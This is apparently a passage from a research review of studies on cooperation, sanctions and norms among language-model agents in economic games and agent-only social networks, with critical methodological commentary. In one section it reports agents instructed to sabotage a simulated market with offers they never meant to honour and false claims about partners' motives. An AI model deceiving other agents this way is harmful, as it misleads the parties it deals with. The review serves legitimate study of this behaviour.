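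If all seven agents join this group, one that withholds its 20 tokens gains about 15.4. The other six can make this unprofitable by spending one punishment token each, which would cost the free rider 18 tokens in total. But each member would do better to leave the punishing to others, so punishment creates a second free-rider problem.

The models fell into four patterns:

| Pattern | Models | Average contribution, out of 20 |
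|---|---|---|
| Increasingly cooperative | Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o | 13.7 to 18.7 |
| Increasingly defecting | o1-mini | 5.4 |
| No change | o3-mini with low or medium reasoning | 9.3 and 11.1 |
| Unstable | o1-preview, o3-mini with high reasoning | 9.2 and 12.6 |

None of the cooperative models was a reasoning model. Agents in the "no change" pattern stuck to a fixed amount whatever happened, while those in the unstable pattern swung between cooperating and defecting. The unstable pattern is based on one run per model, compared with five for the other patterns.

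Three of the four cooperative models joined the group with sanctions at least 97% of the time, but they hardly ever punished anyone. GPT-4o gave only rewards, and Llama imposed about one punishment for every 17 rewards. In the human experiment this one is based on, people punished more often than they rewarded. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so if all the members reward each other equally, they end up where they started, and the rewards express approval more than they provide an incentive.

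An unused threat of punishment can still deter. But every run offered the group with sanctions, so it is unknown whether these models would have cooperated as much without it. o3-mini with medium reasoning joined that group in every round and still gave only about half its tokens, so membership alone was not enough to ensure full cooperation.

The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* attributes the failures to reasoning, and o1-mini did justify contributing nothing by citing the lack of enforcement in the group without sanctions. Yet it chose that group 72% of the time. Zhu and colleagues offer a different account, in which reasoning models follow incentives and so cooperate when a good reputation benefits them. Their reasoning models were newer, except for o4-mini, which dates from roughly the same period. Their agents were also explicitly told to pursue their own interest, while those in *Corrupted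 by Reasoning* had no stated goal, so the two accounts may describe different tasks.

### One sanction under four names

In the public goods games of Fehr and Gächter, fines made people contribute much more. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found no such gain with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Four agents played ten rounds, and after each round they could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. At every size, agents contributed slightly less in the last round with this option than without it (0.3 to 2.3 tokens less).

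Part of the explanation may be that the agents often punished the wrong players. In three of the six model sizes, agents punished higher contributors clearly more. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each extra token a player contributed drew roughly 0.6 more punishment points. The largest model, at 32 billion parameters, tended to punish low contributors instead. Revenge doesn't explain the pattern, because agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish others in the next round.

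Teo also kept the sanction the same and changed only its name. The table shows average contributions in the last round:

| Model size, in billions of parameters | No sanction | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

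Teo concludes that the sanction lowered contributions through its economic cost rather than its connotations. If it worked mainly as a symbol of disapproval, the word "punishment" should have a stronger effect than a neutral word like "points", and in the same direction at every size, but it doesn't.

The labels may still have mattered. With the 14-billion model, contributions were 4.8 tokens lower with "points" than with "punishment", more than twice the drop from adding a "deduction". An agent that considered only the payoffs would ignore the name. At three of the four sizes, contributions were also higher with "deduction" and "punishment", which both suggest a loss, than with "fee" and "points". This could be chance, since the averages come without margins of error and nobody predicted the pattern.

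The test has a more basic problem. Teo states that the appendix reproduces every prompt exactly, but none of the contribution prompts there mentions a punishment stage. The sanction and its name appear only when agents decide whom to punish. If the appendix is complete, agents deciding what to contribute had no warning of a sanction and could at most notice that they had earned less than expected. The sanction's name could then affect how agents punish, but it couldn't deter free riding. A better test would state the sanction in the contribution prompt and vary its name and size separately.

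### Four mechanisms in the same games

Free riders can do less damage if the game gives players a selfish reason to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to do this. Six models played four social dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points. As in the experiment by Kundu and colleagues, recent models almost always defected without any of these incentives, while GPT-4o often cooperated. The recent models defected whether or not they reasoned first, so reasoning can't be the only cause of free riding.

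Their prisoner's dilemma gives each player 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The four mechanisms change it as follows:

- **Repetition.** The same two players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. As in the repeated game described earlier, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if this probability is at least 50%.
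- **Reputation.** Each player gets a new partner every round, who can see its recent record. Defecting can cost as much as under repetition, but only if strangers are willing to punish it.
- **Mediation.** A player can let a mediator choose for it by a published rule, such as "cooperate if both players delegate, otherwise defect". If the partner delegates, delegating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1.
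- **Contract.** The players can agree on payments that the program then enforces. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating is then best whatever the other player does.

In the last two, each agent proposes a mediator or a contract, and the agents choose one proposal by approval voting, in which a voter can support several. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation between players who only want points, as long as the repeated games are likely enough to continue and, for reputation, the record is detailed enough. The agents did much better with some than with others. On the scale below, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 the result if everyone cooperates:

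| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well make up a growing share of the population. The models themselves don't learn. Scores rise under a mechanism because the models that handle it badly die out, whereas without a mechanism the cooperative GPT-4o dies out.

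Reputation did badly partly because agents misread good records, cooperating less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. Reputation also worked better when further rounds were less likely, although a good reputation is worth less then. Neither result makes sense for a player who wants points.

Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the agents in *CoopEval* had to interpret bare histories without a shared norm, which may explain why reputation did better in ALIGN. There, a witness interprets the record for the next donor, for example in a message of praise. But the two studies also used different games, and ALIGN's main tests ran one model at a time, while *CoopEval* mixed six. Adding a witness's judgement to the histories in *CoopEval* would show how much that judgement helps. Tewolde also cautions that the ranking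 applies only to these particular versions of the mechanisms.

### How much structure a market needs

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, asked how much structure a market needs in addition to talk. They simulated a market of 18 agents, all copies of DeepSeek-V3. Each agent makes one of three goods but benefits only from consuming the other two. A unit costs 1 point to make and is worth 3 to an agent that needs it. The agent that receives a trade offer can take the goods and deliver nothing. Agents can always send private and public messages. Ng and Shen tell them in their prompts that they have no obligation to cooperate.

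The researchers ran this market for 200 rounds under eight sets of rules. From round 51 onwards, they added scripted "trolls" that always cheat, until these made up 16 of the 34 agents. The table shows the average points that an honest agent earned:

| Added to talk | Rounds 1–50, no trolls | Rounds 151–200, 16 trolls | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
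| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly punishment by other agents | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Four of the seven additions did worse than talk alone. With talk alone, honest agents earned only 11% less at the end than at the start, even though almost half the population were cheats by then. This doesn't show that talk kept the market going, because agents in every version also remembered who had cheated them and could refuse to trade, and no version removed the messages.

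With costly punishment, honest agents earned 41% less than with talk alone even in the first 50 rounds, before any trolls arrived. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to agents leaving it to others to punish cheats. That can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished anyone, the market should have performed about as well as with talk alone. Honest agents may have been punishing one another, since each point spent on punishment destroyed three of someone else's. This could happen because agents don't always punish only cheats; Teo's often punished generous players.

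Contracts ranked first in *CoopEval* but fifth in the market. In *CoopEval*, one vote settled the contract before play. In the market, agents had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each trade, and they broke 21% of the contracts that came due. An agent that broke a contract lost 6 points to the victim. With a mediator, each side had to make only one decision, and after that neither could cheat.

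Each set of rules had just one run, so the smaller differences mean little. In a later test, Ng and Shen replaced the scripted trolls in the mediated market with language-model agents instructed to sabotage it. The first version of the instructions raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. They suggest that the saboteurs provided extra trade, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the increase. The mediator's lead over free choice of partners was only 15%, about the same size.

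The most damaging saboteurs lowered earnings by 13%. They sent attractive offers they never meant to honour, and they told agents about real trades but added false claims about a partner's motives. Honest agents could check the trades in the public record but not the motives. The mediator could guarantee delivery once two agents had agreed to trade, but it couldn't make them trust each other enough to agree.

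### A classic experiment with agents as subjects

In *Behavior in Silico*, Dante used language-model agents to recreate the experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner in which talk raised cooperation even without fines. Dante reports that the agents reproduced its central results.

This agreement could mean that agents respond to talk and fines much as people do, or that the models' training data described such a well-known experiment. A second chapter of the dissertation varies the prompts, models, property rights and ways of governing the group, and adds uncertainty and hostile agents. These variations are useful because a model that had only memorised the published findings would be less able to rely on them in an unfamiliar version. Testing cases in which the incentives favour a different result from the famous one would be even more useful.

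### Who can be deterred

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that researchers should test a model together with the institution it works in, since agents that behave well individually can still ruin a shared resource. It argues that agents need to understand a sanction, which should also be legitimate, proportionate and reversible, but it doesn't call for more punishment. The results for costly punishment in the market support this caution.

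Another reason to design institutions, according to Tewolde, is that the owner of a platform can't control what other people's agents want, so the rules should make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. But an owner who doesn't know what the agents want also doesn't know whether they mind losing points. *CoopEval* tested its contracts on agents told to maximise points. An agent told to finish a job quickly might break a contract and accept the penalty, and one playing a generous character might cooperate without a contract.

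An agent ordered to maximise its points may not do so. Tewolde and colleagues describe cases in which GPT-4o recognised that delegating to the mediator was its best option, but chose at random to stay unpredictable. It scored only 0.24 with mediation, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored about 0.86. An experimenter could test the objection by offering the same contract with and without the order to maximise points, and raising the penalty from too small to large enough. If the size of the penalty affected the behaviour of only the agents given the order, the objection would be right about fines.

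The objection has less force against institutions that limit what an agent can do. A mediator needs agents to delegate to it, but after that their motives no longer matter. An institution can return a stolen catch without the thief's cooperation. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared body of knowledge. Some of these agents remember nothing between sessions and lose little when others disapprove of them, so the rules combine deterrence with containment. Suspending an agent's privileges limits the damage it can do, even if the suspension doesn't deter it. In more serious cases, the system also notifies the agent's operator, who can pause the agent and fix the problem. The operator may have money or a reputation to lose, so a penalty might deter the operator even if it doesn't deter the agent.

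## Observations of agent societies left to run

Researchers have also watched agents that stay in one environment for days or weeks and mostly choose their own activities. Nobody varies one rule at a time in these societies, so it is easier to see which habits appear than to find out why.

### What agents could do on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network similar to Reddit, opened in January 2026. Only AI agents could take part, but people could watch. Agents could write posts, comment on them, follow each other, vote posts and comments up or down, and start communities on any topic. Upvotes raised an agent's "karma", a public popularity score.

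In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found no reward or other practical motive for agents to take part. Votes had a small lasting effect because posts with many upvotes appeared higher in the feed, but karma brought no practical benefit. Agents with negative karma even received comments on a larger share of their posts than average (50% against 40%). The closest thing to a social dilemma was that any agent could fill the feed with spam without losing anything.

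Agents usually joined Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. Once an owner had added Moltbook, the program fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals (every 30 minutes from early February), and the agent worked through it by looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. The instructions also told agents to "be the friend who shows up". Agents that turned up and chatted were therefore partly following instructions.

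### Whether votes and company changed the agents

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether taking part in Moltbook changed what agents wrote. The researchers took about 290,000 posts from the site's launch to 8 February and measured how similar they were by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To study votes, they compared an agent's next ten posts with the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring of its previous ten. The new posts were not closer to the high-scoring ones, and the results were almost the same when they shuffled the scores at random. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's later posts more like it either, and the most influential agents changed from day to day. The researchers conclude that Moltbook shows no robust socialisation, by which they mean changes in behaviour that come from sustained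 interaction.

They also published 45 posts of their own, which asked other agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received comments that pointed to real accounts or posts. The researchers infer that the agents had no shared memory. But silence was common on Moltbook. In the two other large studies, which cover longer periods, only 34% and 40% of posts received a comment, so 15 out of 45 is an ordinary result. (In the early data of Li and colleagues, the share was 81%.)

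In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about votes: that agents respond strongly to social rewards, as people do. They followed 148,335 agents over the first month, found each agent's most upvoted post, and calculated what share of its posts came afterwards. Among the more popular half of the agents that had received upvotes, this share ranged from about 60% for those with the most karma to about 35% for those with the least.

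This measure is weak evidence for that conclusion. Suppose votes have no influence, and each of an agent's *n* posts is equally likely to be its most popular. On average, (*n* − 1)/2 posts will then follow the most popular one, a share of (*n* − 1)/(2*n*). This is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten, and almost 50% for one with a hundred. Chance alone could therefore explain the 35%, and part of the rise with karma might occur only because popular agents wrote more posts. Chance does not explain the excess above 50%, but early posts had an advantage. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32% when activity surged in early February.

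Feng and colleagues also report that 71% of agents wrote posts less like their self-descriptions after their most popular post than before it. They attribute this to the reward of popularity, but the resemblance declined over an agent's first week anyway, so the passage of time could produce the same result.

The two studies' findings about votes can both be correct, because one mainly measured how much agents posted and the other what they posted. Agents might post more after a successful post without writing more posts like it. An agent that wanted upvotes would probably do both.

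### Complaints that cost the offender nothing

On 9 February, the day after Li and colleagues' data end, agents published 356,389 posts in mbc-20, a token-trading system in which an agent "mints" a token by posting a short piece of code. These posts made up 96% of that day's total and 57% of the month's. Most communities had nothing to do with tokens, so Feng and colleagues could use the posts to see whether agents would defend a community's norms.

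Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed mbc-20 minting in communities not devoted to it, and a language model classified 305 of them as complaints. One read, "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Some complaints came from communities that the spam had never reached. The researchers describe the complaints as norm enforcement by verbal objection.

The complaints show that agents objected, but the study didn't test whether the offenders minted less afterwards. There was about one complaint for every 2,000 minting posts. The complaints were separate posts about the minting, so the agents responsible may never have read them. Feng and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Manik and Wang, who found that posts with instructions to act were more likely to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour. Because these warnings were direct replies, the offenders might at least have seen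 them.

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook and found no evidence that agents enforced norms. Every agent could downvote without giving anything up, a symbolic sanction much like the disapproval points in the experiment by Masclet and colleagues, but agents rarely did. Posts received 19,340 downvotes and about 3.2 million upvotes, so downvotes made up 0.6% of votes, compared with 10% to 20% on Reddit. The ten accounts that an automatic classifier identified as the largest sources of toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

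The two studies differ more in terminology than in their findings. Some agents complained in words, very few downvoted, and nobody has shown that either reaction restrained an offender. If enforcement requires an effect on the offender, neither study found enforcement.

### Rules in a checklist

*Form Without Function* concluded that Moltbook had all the features of a social network but little social life. Among posts that received comments, 91.4% of authors never joined the discussion, and on 85.6% of the posts no comment received a reply. Only 3.3% of the connections between agents were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. The first comment on a post typically arrived within a minute. About 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to what they answered, according to a classifier trained on human debates.

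The checklist may explain part of this. Until about 1 March, it had no step that told agents to look for replies to their own posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 old versions of Moltbook's instruction files and compared behaviour before and after each change, which makes the site an accidental experiment on rules:

| New rule | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
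| Limit of 3 posts and 20 comments on an agent's first day | Posts per new agent | 3.78 | 3.57 |
| The same limit | Posts and comments per new agent | 32.91 | 3.96 |
| No cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | Share of posts there about cryptocurrency | 40.5% | 35.7% |
| Reply to activity on your own posts first | Threads in which the author took part | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Upvote whatever you genuinely enjoy | Comments that received upvotes | 4.4% | 4.8% |
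| Don't post just because time has passed | Posts per day on the whole site | 33,868 | 17,616 |

The figures do not fully support Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that hard constraints work, while agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. That conclusion would fit the distinction between enforced and symbolic rules. However, the instruction to reply to others first was an explicit step with top priority, and it had no visible effect in the following four days of data. The number of posts also halved after agents were advised not to post out of habit, although this was only soft guidance.

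The limit on new agents didn't work as a simple cap either. Comments per new agent fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below the 20 that the rule allowed, so something other than the limit must have reduced them. The average number of posts stayed above the supposed maximum of 3. After the ban on cryptocurrency promotion, daily cryptocurrency posts in the general community fell by 83%, but the shares in the table imply that other posts there also fell, by about 79%. Moltbook had no comparison group that kept the old rules, so nobody can tell how much of any change came from the new ones.

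### Where the 6.7% comes from

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports that 90,704 agents on Moltbook succeeded in 6.7% of cooperative tasks, citing a paper by Yee and Sharma. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) gives the same numbers and explains how the success rate was obtained. Both reports of the figure appear to come from the same analysis.

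Nobody had given these agents a task. Yee and Koh searched 60,045 technical discussions for those with at least three agents, five comments, a technical keyword and a duration of 30 minutes or more. This left 164 discussions. A program then gave each a quality score between 0 and 1:

- up to 0.30 for containing code
- up to 0.30 for the length and emotional tone of the comments
- up to 0.20 for including tests of the code
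- up to 0.20 for code that a Python program could parse

A discussion counted as a success if it scored at least 0.5, and about 11 of the 164 did. A discussion without code could score at most 0.30, so it failed even if the agents had solved the problem in plain English. The success rate is therefore a better measure of how often agents posted code than of how often they worked together successfully.

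Discussions between several agents also scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than similar threads by a single agent. Yee and Koh attribute this to the effort of coordinating but acknowledge that groups may have been discussing harder problems. The successful group discussions had more participants than the unsuccessful ones, which doesn't suggest that extra agents simply hindered the work. Neither comparison tests cooperation in a social dilemma, because no agent stood to gain by leaving the work to others.

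### Owners and the feed

Each agent on Moltbook had an owner who chose its model, could write its instructions, and could tell it what to post. Feng and colleagues cite Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*, which used the timing of activity to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour and found that people had started many of the viral phenomena. A manifesto or a new religion on Moltbook might therefore have come from an owner who found it amusing, so it is weak evidence of what agents do when left alone.

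Some accounts may not have used a language model for each action. The busiest account that remained active took 58,995 actions, typically 12 milliseconds apart, which suggests a script that posted in batches. The account with the most karma had written only four posts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that its score came from outside the normal voting system. Controlled experiments have found large differences between models, but the dataset that Yee and Koh used doesn't record which model ran each agent.

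It's also unclear what the agents remembered. Li and colleagues list memory as one of the agents' features, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say they have no lasting memory between sessions. An agent that forgets every other agent it meets can't return a favour or avoid one that cheated it.

The feed also makes the agents' behavior hard to interpret, because they mostly reacted to whatever it showed them. Posts with early upvotes appeared higher up, where they could attract comments and more upvotes. An agent may therefore have been popular because its posts were visible, not because other agents respected it. Agents that seemed to ignore each other may never have seen each other's posts.

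Shared instructions can also produce behavior that looks like a shared norm. Every posting example in Moltbook's files used the general community, and 63% of all posts ended up there. Feng and colleagues found recurring patterns of posts in 130 of 189 communities and interpret them as norms, but some of these patterns were the minting code. When thousands of agents copy one template, the similarity of their posts is not evidence that they expect anything of one another.

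Agents with a consequential shared task organised on a large scale in 2026. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) gives whether agents have such a task as one possible reason why accounts of agent societies conflict.

### Towns with laws and deaths

In Emergence World, which the company Emergence AI published in 2026, agents needed energy to survive, so they could lose more than karma. Each town had ten agents, who could make laws and vote on them, and ran for up to 15 days. According to the company's report, agents in the town that ran on Claude cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, with 98% approval. Agents in the town that ran on GPT-5-mini broke few laws, but all died.

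The agents in the Claude town voted often and almost unanimously. Each proposal received 5.7 votes on average, from a little over half of the ten agents. As in the controlled experiments on votes, this agreement is weak evidence of deliberation, because agents with a bias towards "yes" might have approved almost anything. A few deliberately harmful proposals would have tested whether the agents were reading what they voted for.

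The GPT-5-mini town shows why a low crime rate is a poor measure of cooperation. An agent can obey every law and still fail to gather energy or help a neighbour who is running out. An agent that does very little will break few laws but may starve. An observer who counted only offences would consider such a group orderly even if few of its members survived.

There are too few runs to attribute these differences to the models with any confidence. The ten agents in a town also aren't independent observations, because they react to each other, and one early quarrel or good idea can affect them all. Running each town many times from the same start would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

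The deaths were persistent consequences, like the empty reserves in the experiment by Downes and colleagues, but they existed only inside the simulation.

### Talk that fades and texts that last

Agents in *TerraLingua*, the simulated world with the threatening notice mentioned earlier, must also find energy to survive. They live on a grid, where they eat food, give energy to their neighbours or take it from them, and spend energy to produce offspring. Each step uses energy. An agent dies when it runs out or reaches the end of a fixed lifespan, and its prompt includes its remaining energy and lifespan.

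A message reaches only agents close enough to see the sender, and it appears in their prompts at the next step. After that, it survives only if an agent copies it into its memory, a short text that each agent rewrites at every step. Two agents that agree to share food can therefore lose the agreement by summarizing carelessly, and their offspring will know of it only if another agent tells them.

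Agents can also write artifacts, texts that stay in one place or pass between agents. An artifact can outlast its author, and any agent that enters the artifact's square reads it. The paper compares messages to oral tradition and artifacts to written tradition. In one run, early artifacts recorded first meetings and offers to collaborate. Later ones developed these into a formal protocol for sharing energy and then a detailed master plan.

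Agents used other artifacts to argue about authority. In one, an agent ordered all beings to report to a particular square and threatened "decisive action" against those who refused. Over the next hundred steps, agents wrote several manifestos urging others to pursue their own goals, including one that described mandates as outdated. A new command then repeated the threat. These texts show that agents responded to each other's rules, but not how many obeyed, because the program doesn't force anyone to report.

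Some agents backed their threats with action. In one early exchange, being11 took energy from being14, which took energy back and warned that it would defend itself. Being11 then moved away "to find resources and avoid conflict". The warning may have persuaded being11 to leave, but it had also just lost energy it needed to live, so we can't tell what effect the warning alone would have had.

*TerraLingua* compares worlds with scarce and abundant food. Abundance should weaken the reasons both to share and to steal, because an agent can manage by itself. But the worlds also differ in layout, with food spread fairly evenly across the grid when it is abundant and grouped in a few clusters when it is scarce. Clusters bring agents closer together, and only nearby agents can hear each other. If norms develop differently under scarcity, the cause could be greater need, more frequent contact, or both.

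A further condition, with inert artifacts, is more relevant to what talk can do without a lasting record. The paper concludes that persistent artifacts support cooperative structures and informal norms when agents are under pressure to survive. This suggests that norms carried by talk alone would be more fragile, at least among agents with short memories and short lives. Talk could still support cooperation for a few rounds among players who see the whole history, as players do in many of the controlled experiments.

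The evidence for this conclusion has two weaknesses. First, another language model, the "AI Anthropologist", read the logs and judged which behaviours and texts counted as social organisation, and such a reader may mistake institutional language for actual institutions. Second, some artifacts marked paths that other agents used to find food, so a society without working artifacts loses practical information as well as rules. A version in which agents could record where food was, but not what others ought to do, would help to separate the two effects.

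## Direct comparisons of agents with human data

Comparisons across experiments with different rules can mislead, so some researchers give agents a game that people have already played. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), also by Teo, lists fifteen studies that compare language models directly with people in strategic games, each with at least one measure of how far the models and people differ. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people in earlier experiments.

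### Where agents start and where they finish

Bin Tareaf's SILICA is the most systematic test of this kind. It covers twelve open-weight models in 9,115 runs of five games: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, a set of bargaining games, a game about undercutting an opponent's request for money, and a game in which a population has to agree on a name.

For public goods and bargaining, Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests. An ordinary significance test looks for evidence of a difference, so noisy data can hide a large one. An equivalence test requires evidence that the difference is small. In the public goods game, the 90% confidence interval for a model's average contribution had to lie within 10 percentage points of the human figure. Bin Tareaf fixed this margin before the first run. The table shows contributions without punishment, as a share of each player's tokens:

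| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |
| Phi-3 mini | 53% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |

Eight of these eleven models passed the test in the first round, but none passed in the last. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions declined, and they started far too low. In Teo's study, the contributions of Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes also stayed flat or rose, while those of 96 people in St. Gallen fell.

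Even the first-round match is weaker than it appears. Qwen3-14B groups gave half their tokens in every run, as they would if each agent picked the middle of the range, whereas people's contributions vary much more. Qwen2.5-7B passed, but its average was exactly on the edge of the margin for a match.

Agents may still respond to what others do, even though their contributions didn't decline. Free riders set off the decline in human groups, and Downes and colleagues found no free riders among their 540 agents. Conditional cooperators who all start by contributing half could keep doing so indefinitely. But conditional cooperation less easily explains why seven of the models raised their contributions.

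In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, human cooperation usually averages between 20% and 50%. No model fell in that range. Ten cooperated more than 70% of the time and two less than 10%.

### Punishment and the order of the options

Punishment raised contributions steeply in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. In SILICA, it lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, by up to 53 percentage points. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change. Bin Tareaf concludes that agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people.

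They may also have punished the wrong players, as Teo's agents often did. Four of the models in the table already contributed at least 97% by the last round, so punishment could hardly raise their contributions. In human groups, punishment works largely by preventing a decline in contributions, which never occurred among these agents.

The punishment rules also differ slightly. In SILICA, each token spent on punishment removes three from the target. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the source of the human figure, fines took a percentage of the target's earnings.

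Bin Tareaf also made changes that should not matter to a player who understands the game. Reversing the order in which the two actions were listed lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. Such large effects were uncommon. Changing only how information was presented had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing what the agents were told, such as by adding a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. Nobody tested people on the same variations, so SILICA can't show how much more sensitive agents are than people.

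### When the familiar answer no longer pays

Bin Tareaf tested whether models were repeating famous results from their training data by changing the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour was no longer advantageous.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of 100 points. If the responder accepts, they divide the points as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about points should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about a third.

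In the altered version, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points, so it pays more to reject an offer of 33 but accept one of 45. A responder who copies people and one who maximizes points would both reject 20 and accept 45, so those offers do little to distinguish them. Their choices differ only on offers between about 30 and 40.

In seven of nine models, the proposers never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave the responders a fixed series of offers: 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50. The table shows the highest offer that each of seven models generally refused:

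| | Rejecting pays 0 | Rejecting pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice for a player who wants points | None | 37 or 40 |
| R1-Distill 7B | – | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 30 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | None |

Bin Tareaf counts only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason, as having set its limit correctly. That may be unfair to Qwen2.5-7B. A model loses nothing by refusing an offer of exactly 40, so Qwen2.5-7B's limit was just as good if it refused lower offers as reliably as R1-Distill did. At the other extreme, Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when it could have had 40.

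Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted offers of 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 points less than refusing would have. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised human limit. But a model that copied people should also have refused low offers in the ordinary game, and Qwen3-32B didn't. It may have accounted for the points it now got for refusing, but miscalculated.

The same model, Qwen3-32B, showed a clearer sign of playing from memory in the prisoner's dilemma. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better choice in every round. The model never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting in the last round is a familiar pattern in the original game, but the new payoffs gave the model no reason to do it.

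### An explanation that failed a control

In the naming game, the program repeatedly pairs up 24 agents at random, and each agent in a pair picks one of ten names. A convention exists once at least 95% of the last 50 meetings produce a match. Human groups always reach a convention, and most of the models did too. Six models reached one within 50 meetings, the earliest the program could detect it. Bin Tareaf kept full records for five of these six, and in all five, both agents picked the first name on the list in each of the first twenty meetings.

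He first concluded that the agents had retrieved a shared answer from their training instead of negotiating. However, all the agents had seen the names in the same order, so they could match just by choosing the first one. The program also replaced any unreadable reply with that name.

Bin Tareaf then shuffled the list separately for each agent and replaced unreadable replies with random names. The five models still settled on the same name as before, but needed 75 to 129 meetings. They shared a preference for that name, which the shuffle could not remove, but they also had disagreements to resolve that the common order had hidden. Qwen2.5-7B reached agreement in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before.

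Bin Tareaf grades claims on three levels. He gives the middle grade to the finding that agents form conventions, because it held in most of his variations. He grades every other claim "exploratory", the lowest level, and no claim qualifies as transferable to people. He added the grades after depositing his analysis plan. His models are also much smaller than the leading ones.

### Newer models and a shared disaster

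Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five newer or larger models in a game with a clear human benchmark. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reaches 120, they keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, a disaster destroys everything they have left, with a probability stated in the prompt.

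If all six players pay an equal share, each ends with 20 units. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of 36 units when the risk is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

Four of the models paid roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 also paid when the risk was zero, although paying then benefits nobody. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk but paid its full share at 10% risk.

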